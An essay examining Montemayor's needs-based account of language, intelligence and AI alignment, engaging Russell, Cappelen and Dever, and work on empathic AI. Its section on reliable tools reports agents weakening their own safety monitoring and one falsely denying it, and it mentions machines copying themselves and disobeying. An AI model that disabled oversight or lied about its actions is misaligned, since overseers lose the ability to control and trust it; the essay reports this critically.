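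Some philosophers would say that a system with the right input-output architecture needs nothing more to be intelligent. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that an architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it. On that view, a system with such an architecture could not be merely simulating intelligence.

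Montemayor says that simulated emotion is manipulative, at least in ordinary human settings, but that simulated intelligence is still intelligence. This seems to undermine his case against EEI, which he describes as a simulation. But he makes the claim on the condition that intelligence is defined as problem-solving. If intelligence is only a matter of reaching solutions, then simulated intelligence is intelligence in the same way that a simulated sum is a sum. His own definition also requires needs, which a simulation could leave out.

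Montemayor is less careful later, when he discusses Turing's idea of a machine that learns like a child. He says that simulating intelligence "can certainly count as intelligence", because satisfying representational needs requires only unemotional information processing. This fits his definition only if the child machine already has representational needs, and he denies that GPT-3 has any.

### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

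AI systems have since become much better at work that seems to require attention. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot. METR has since added tasks estimated to take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

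A horizon of one hour that doubles every four months grows to a full working day within a year. To finish a day's work, a system has to break it into parts, remember what it has tried, abandon approaches that fail and decide when it has finished. Montemayor describes attention as doing much the same things. He could still put these agents in the EEI class, since people set the tasks. But in 2023 he could cite blunders as evidence that attention was missing, and that evidence has become much weaker.

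His remark about finding good problems has held up better. Newsroom America also describes two tests that call for judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably because developers can easily train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but nobody can quickly check whether a research question was worth asking.

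This result is a weak test of Montemayor's view. He would expect a system without curiosity to do badly here, but the models were failing at a task METR had set them, and better training might fix that. If it did, he would still say they had no curiosity.

### A talking library or a full-blown mind

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) traces disputes about these systems to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. Two recent works on agency illustrate this, and Montemayor's view is much closer to one than to the other.

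Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent. They set three conditions:

- An agent is the product of its own activity, as an organism is when it maintains and repairs its body.
- It generates its own norms or goals.
- It is the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its surroundings.

They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. They call it a "library-that-talks". It can carry out tasks that have a purpose built into them, but it has no purposes of its own. People help turn its output into a real conversation by how they engage with it. They do not mean the term dismissively, and they warn that writing these systems off as mere statistics hides how much the systems can change what people do.

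Montemayor lacked a way to look for autonomy without first deciding what counts as a need, and these conditions provide one. The third condition now counts less against an AI agent that works for hours after a single instruction, because such an agent starts most of its own steps. Under the first condition, Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model's activity does not even directly affect the model. This is a fair description of a model in use, whose parameters stay fixed. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because a model's own outputs then help determine how its parameters change. Even so, a model does not build or maintain itself as an organism does.

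The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite side in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), where they argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. They then reason that answering a question is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out. They also argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs. They treat these steps as reasonable inferences that strong contrary evidence could defeat.

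Like Montemayor, they set consciousness aside. They also warn against concluding that a system has no mind because it performs poorly. Small children make things up and walk off in the middle of conversations, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. This is a good reason not to rely much on the bridge example.

Montemayor thinks that GPT-3's replies are not a speaker's answers because it has no aims of its own, whereas Cappelen and Dever start from the premise that ChatGPT gives answers and infer that it must have aims. Their inference depends on "it answers our questions" being a neutral description, but people also say that a satnav tells them to turn left, without crediting it with intentions. They spend a chapter arguing that talk about ChatGPT is neither loose nor a pretence, and they point out that we recognise other people's minds without examining their brains.

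That comparison is less helpful than it looks. When a stranger gives a sensible answer, by far the best explanation is that she understood the question. A language model has learned from an enormous number of human answers, so there is at least one other serious explanation for its fluency. Cappelen and Dever may still be right, but their opening observation needs more support than it would with a person.

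Even if Cappelen and Dever's argument works, it shows that language models have goals, while Montemayor requires them to have needs. A system could have the goal of answering a question without being any worse off if it failed. Cappelen and Dever suggest that their method could be extended to show that things can go better or worse for a language model. One of the eight objections they answer is that nothing can be good or bad for a language model. Montemayor could give up the bridge example, and perhaps grant that language models have goals, and still keep most of his account. But if he granted that they have well-being, he would have to reconsider whether they have needs.

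## What the account of language implies for value alignment

Montemayor also uses needs to explain why people's values agree as much as they do. He thinks we cannot understand value alignment between people and AI systems until we understand how people align their values with one another.

Montemayor gives the example of two friends who see a squirrel in a park. One points, the other looks, and they agree about what is there because the squirrel is real and both are attending to it. They also agree about why they are looking. Friends on a walk might joke about the squirrel, while two biologists might want to classify it. He thinks people come to share values in a similar way, although nobody can point at friendship or fairness. People have similar needs for knowledge, affection and control over their own lives, so they find similar things worth pursuing.

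This produces only rough agreement, because people rank their needs differently and disagree about how to meet them. Montemayor writes that when Mexico signed the North American Free Trade Agreement, its government claimed to be freeing Indigenous communities by giving individuals property rights, but the change took away the collective ownership those communities depended on. Both sides could say they were defending freedom. He therefore prefers to start from needs and capacities, which he thinks vary less between people than preferences do. He concludes that the best route to AI alignment is attention that serves needs similar to ours.

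### Words without a shared purpose

Montemayor warns that talking to systems without needs like ours risks "manipulative and farcical communication". "Farcical" seems fair for some cases, such as a grieving man confiding his feelings in reply to an automated condolence message. The charge of manipulation is more serious and needs more support, because manipulating someone normally involves wanting something from them, and on Montemayor's account a language model wants nothing.

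The purpose could come from whoever deploys the model. In the abstract of *Language and Intelligence*, Montemayor says that companies would probably soon be able to use GPT-3 and its successors commercially, and he warns of "fake and unreliable linguistic exchanges". For example, a shop's chatbot could chat warmly about a customer's children to serve its owner's interest in sales, without having any such interest itself.

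Such systems can influence people. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Apparently a speaker can change what listeners do without sharing their purposes. But persuasion is not always manipulation. A canvasser or a model that gives accurate reasons for supporting a hospital manipulates nobody. The result makes Montemayor's worry more urgent, but it does not show that a lack of shared needs is the cause.

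Human con artists are a reason to doubt that shared needs and joint attention are enough for value alignment. They have the same basic needs as their victims, and they are often very good at joint attention, which helps them work out what a victim will believe.

### Similar needs can make rivals

Similar needs explain why people want the same things, but not why anyone should want other people to have them. For example, suppose two farmers on the same river both need water in a dry summer. They attend to the falling river together, each knows that the other is watching it, and they understand each other well, but they may still end up in court over the water.

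Montemayor discusses the Nazi camps to show that people can pursue an objective effectively without being moral. The camps also count against relying on shared needs for value alignment, since guards and prisoners had the same basic needs.

He could reply that people also have moral and emotional needs, which lead them to care about each other. That is plausible for people, but it makes his proposal for machines harder to defend. He allows that a machine might one day need accurate information and its own maintenance, but he doubts that it could have the emotional needs behind empathy. Unlike a system with no needs, such a machine might want electricity for itself and compete with us for it, with no sympathy to restrain it.

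Montemayor accepts that his approach cannot guarantee success. He is probably right that shared needs help people understand what others value, but getting people to respect those values takes something more, such as sympathy, fair rules or the prospect of meeting again.

### Huckleberry Finn and the several alignment problems

Montemayor holds that there is more than one alignment problem. Epistemic alignment is agreement about what is true, what counts as evidence and what is relevant. Moral alignment is agreement about how to treat others. There are also political questions, such as who has the authority to decide which values a machine should follow.

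Montemayor uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to show that epistemic and moral alignment can conflict. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to do so. Montemayor follows the philosopher Nomy Arpaly in holding that Huck acts well because he is aware of Jim's dignity. A machine that followed Huck's beliefs, or the law and opinion of his town, would have turned Jim in.

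The example shows that a person can hold the accepted opinion and still do better by acting against it, which is a narrower point than Montemayor wants to make. He calls Huck's belief "veridical", or true, because the law and culture of the time did condemn helping Jim. But "the law forbids this" and "this is wrong" are different beliefs, and only the first was true. Someone who knew that slavery was unjust could have helped Jim without any conflict between knowledge and conscience.

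The point still matters for AI because developers have to train models largely on what people say and do. A full record of behaviour in Huck's town would show a great many people upholding slavery and very few defying it. Montemayor argues that even an enormous database of human behaviour cannot determine what is morally valuable, because someone has to interpret the behaviour in light of moral needs.

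### Russell's beneficial AI

Russell's answer to the alignment problem is to build "beneficial" machines, whose actions we can expect to achieve our objectives rather than the machines' own. People cannot state their objectives completely, so Russell's machine starts out uncertain about what they want and learns from how they behave.

Russell gives the example of a woman who wants to stand on top of Mount Everest. A machine that flew her there by helicopter would have misunderstood her, because she wanted to climb it. Montemayor uses the case as evidence that people need autonomy.

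Montemayor objects that preferences are an inadequate basis for alignment. Russell says he is talking about preferences rather than moral values, and that he just wants machines to bring the right pizza and not accidentally destroy the human race. Montemayor replies that this leaves open whose preferences count, which he calls the Authority Problem, and gives no reason to rank a wish to end racism above a wish for pizza.

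Montemayor's main objection is a dilemma. A genuinely intelligent system satisfies needs of its own, so it cannot be fully subservient to ours, while a fully subservient system is a tool and not an intelligent agent. He regards this as a problem of principle that better engineering cannot solve.

The dilemma depends on treating "beneficial" and "subservient" as the same thing. Montemayor writes that no genuinely intelligent AI can be "fully subservient (or beneficial)", but a good doctor benefits her patients without being subservient to them. She has her own needs and refuses some of their requests. Russell also expects beneficial machines to refuse some requests, and thinks they may insist that people stay in charge of their own well-being even when people would rather leave it to the machines.

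Autonomy also comes in degrees. A nurse who follows a doctor's instructions all day would still refuse to give a dose she knew to be fatal. Montemayor grants that some dependence is tolerable and can even be desirable, for example when an agent is learning. He also warns that machines about as intelligent as gorillas could be dangerous if they copied themselves and started to disobey. That is a reason for caution about partly autonomous machines, but it does not show that cooperation with them is impossible.

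Russell could also accept that his machines are tools. Whether a machine is "only a tool" matters much less to someone who wants it to cure diseases and do what people need than to someone who wants to know whether it has a mind. Russell does not define intelligence by needs, so he can build the machine he describes even if Montemayor would not call it intelligent.

Montemayor's objection does hold against anyone who expects to create a new kind of agent with needs of its own and have it exist entirely for our sake. That would be risky, and it would also raise the question of how we ought to treat the agent.

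### Reliable tools that do harm

At one point in the book, Montemayor concludes that "AI is either big trouble or no problem at all". He reasons that autonomous AI would be out of our control, and that AI without autonomy would be mere automation. But a page earlier he describes automation as potentially "a very complex and dangerous tool".

Montemayor's coffee example shows what is wrong with the slogan. The machine that crashes into the coffee shop has no will of its own, and making it more reliable would only make it more certain to reach the shop. He says that "too much reliability without integration" and without sensitivity to relevant information leads to disaster.

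Perhaps Montemayor means only that tools pose no new kind of problem. Elsewhere he says fully subservient AI may pose no risk beyond the ordinary industrial kind, which existing laws cover. But he also says the coffee machine creates industrial and legal risks "in an entirely new way", because it seems autonomous and so makes it unclear who is responsible. This warning contradicts the claim that tools pose no new kind of problem, and it is more convincing.

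Events in 2026 support the warning. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might merely have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

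Nothing in these reports suggests that the agents had needs in Montemayor's sense, so he would presumably class them as tools. If over-persistence is the right explanation, they resemble the coffee machine, which carries out one instruction at the expense of things its owners care about more. In any case, people have to solve a good part of the alignment problem for systems that Montemayor would not call intelligent. He himself writes that we would still need alignment if we only ever built tools.

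### Why moral agency is supposed to need feeling

Montemayor holds that a machine could gain knowledge without having any experiences, but he does not think it could be a moral agent without them. His argument starts from research that divides empathy into three parts:

- Emotional empathy is sharing what another person feels.
- Cognitive empathy is recognising what another person feels.
- Motivational empathy is concern that moves someone to help.

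People with psychopathy can be very good at recognising feelings without sharing them. Montemayor fears the same of machines, which could recognise distress and even act on it but would feel nothing in response. In his view, moral judgment comes from such feelings, and feelings depend on phenomenal consciousness, which he thinks is rooted in the metabolism and emotions of a living body. He therefore thinks a machine could only simulate moral agency.

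Montemayor does not reject ethical rules for machines. An autopilot can keep passengers safe and reasonably comfortable. But a human pilot also understands why an ill passenger's comfort matters more than a joyrider's thrills, and she can fly accordingly. He favours keeping AI out of situations that require this kind of moral understanding.

The link between feeling and morality is weaker than Montemayor suggests. He mentions people who have never been able to feel pain and who learn by inference how injuries affect others. On his account, they cannot know from their own experience what pain is like, and so cannot empathise with it. But surely such a person can care that a friend has broken her leg, and can be to blame for ignoring her. Montemayor could answer that they have other feelings to draw on. That would preserve the claim that a moral agent must feel something, but he would have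 to admit that people can care about a kind of suffering they have never felt.

The claim that consciousness requires a living body is even more speculative. It rests partly on evidence that human emotions are closely tied to the body, but that evidence doesn't show whether other systems could have feelings in some other way.

### Empathy in hospitals

In an earlier paper, *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) make a different argument, that empathic AI in medical care is "either impossible or unethical". They cite evidence that clinical empathy improves care. Patients often hint at a worry before they disclose it, for instance by saying anxiously that a headache keeps coming back, and they say more if the doctor responds to the anxiety. They are more likely to follow treatment when they trust the doctor, and they cope better with a cancer diagnosis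 when they sense that the doctor feels for them.

According to Montemayor and colleagues, a machine cannot provide empathy because it has no motivation to help and does not attend to the patient as another person would. They state that this argument does not depend on phenomenal consciousness. The patient needs to feel something, but the person offering empathy need not be in any special state of feeling. The 2023 book, by contrast, makes feeling essential to empathy.

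The 2021 version fits better with Montemayor's account of language, which also rests on attention and motivation. It would also apply to a conscious machine that had no concern for people. But the paper does not keep to that version consistently, since elsewhere it ties empathy to bodily emotions that resonate with the patient's.

The benefits in the medical evidence depend on what patients perceive, and a machine might produce the same perception, so the evidence doesn't show that imitation must fail. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* cites evidence that people can find AI more empathic than human practitioners, at least in text. It also notes that empathy in health care usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI could plausibly do. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that AI can express empathy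 without the biases that affect people, and that this could improve human welfare despite serious pitfalls.

Montemayor and colleagues reply on ethical grounds that if a patient with dementia believes a machine cares about her, her comfort depends on deceiving her. If a patient knows it is a machine, it may still help her reflect on her feelings, as a diary can, but calling this empathy could lower what people expect of human carers. They worry that hospitals short of money would welcome these lower expectations.

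How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes an AI care assistant from uses such as mental health therapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness, where patients who feel cared for tend to have better outcomes. A reminder to take a tablet does not need to come from someone who cares about the patient. The ethical reply is strongest for therapy, where a patient may reasonably want real concern as well as the benefits of believing in it.

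### Norms of conversation and human rights

If machines cannot be moral agents, people have to supply the standards for them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel propose one way to do this in *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They build on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation is cooperative, so speakers normally try to be truthful, relevant and clear. The right norms also vary with the purpose of the conversation. A model discussing science should stick to what the evidence supports, while one telling a story can make things up. In a political discussion, a model should help people with different views talk to each other civilly.

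A model can follow such norms without sharing human needs. Developers can train it to follow them and then check its output, whereas nobody has a good test for whether it has a stake in the conversation. As Montemayor could object, a model might follow every norm and still share no purpose with the person it is talking to, but the norms directly address the unreliable exchanges he warned about in 2021.

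Another limit of the proposal is that conversational norms forbid an agent from lying about having weakened its monitoring, but not from weakening it. An agent that acts in the world also needs standards for what it does when it is not talking to anyone.

Montemayor looks for those standards in international human rights agreements, which already protect basic needs and freedoms, including education and freedom of thought. He thinks they offer the best standard for making AI benefit everyone. He agrees with an earlier paper by Gabriel that engineers should not try to program one supposedly true moral theory into machines, and he does not want to rely on national laws alone, since they differ between countries and can be unjust. Human rights agreements also partly address the Authority Problem, because they do not leave the choice of values to whoever builds the machine.

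However, human rights agreements mainly bind states, and private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so governments would have to turn the agreements into rules for companies. Rights also conflict, as when one person's freedom of expression threatens another's privacy, and a machine cannot resolve such a conflict just by consulting a list of rights. But the human rights standard does not depend on Montemayor's theory of language. Someone who thinks language models are already intelligent could adopt it for the same reason he does, which is that AI can help meet people's needs or put those needs at risk.
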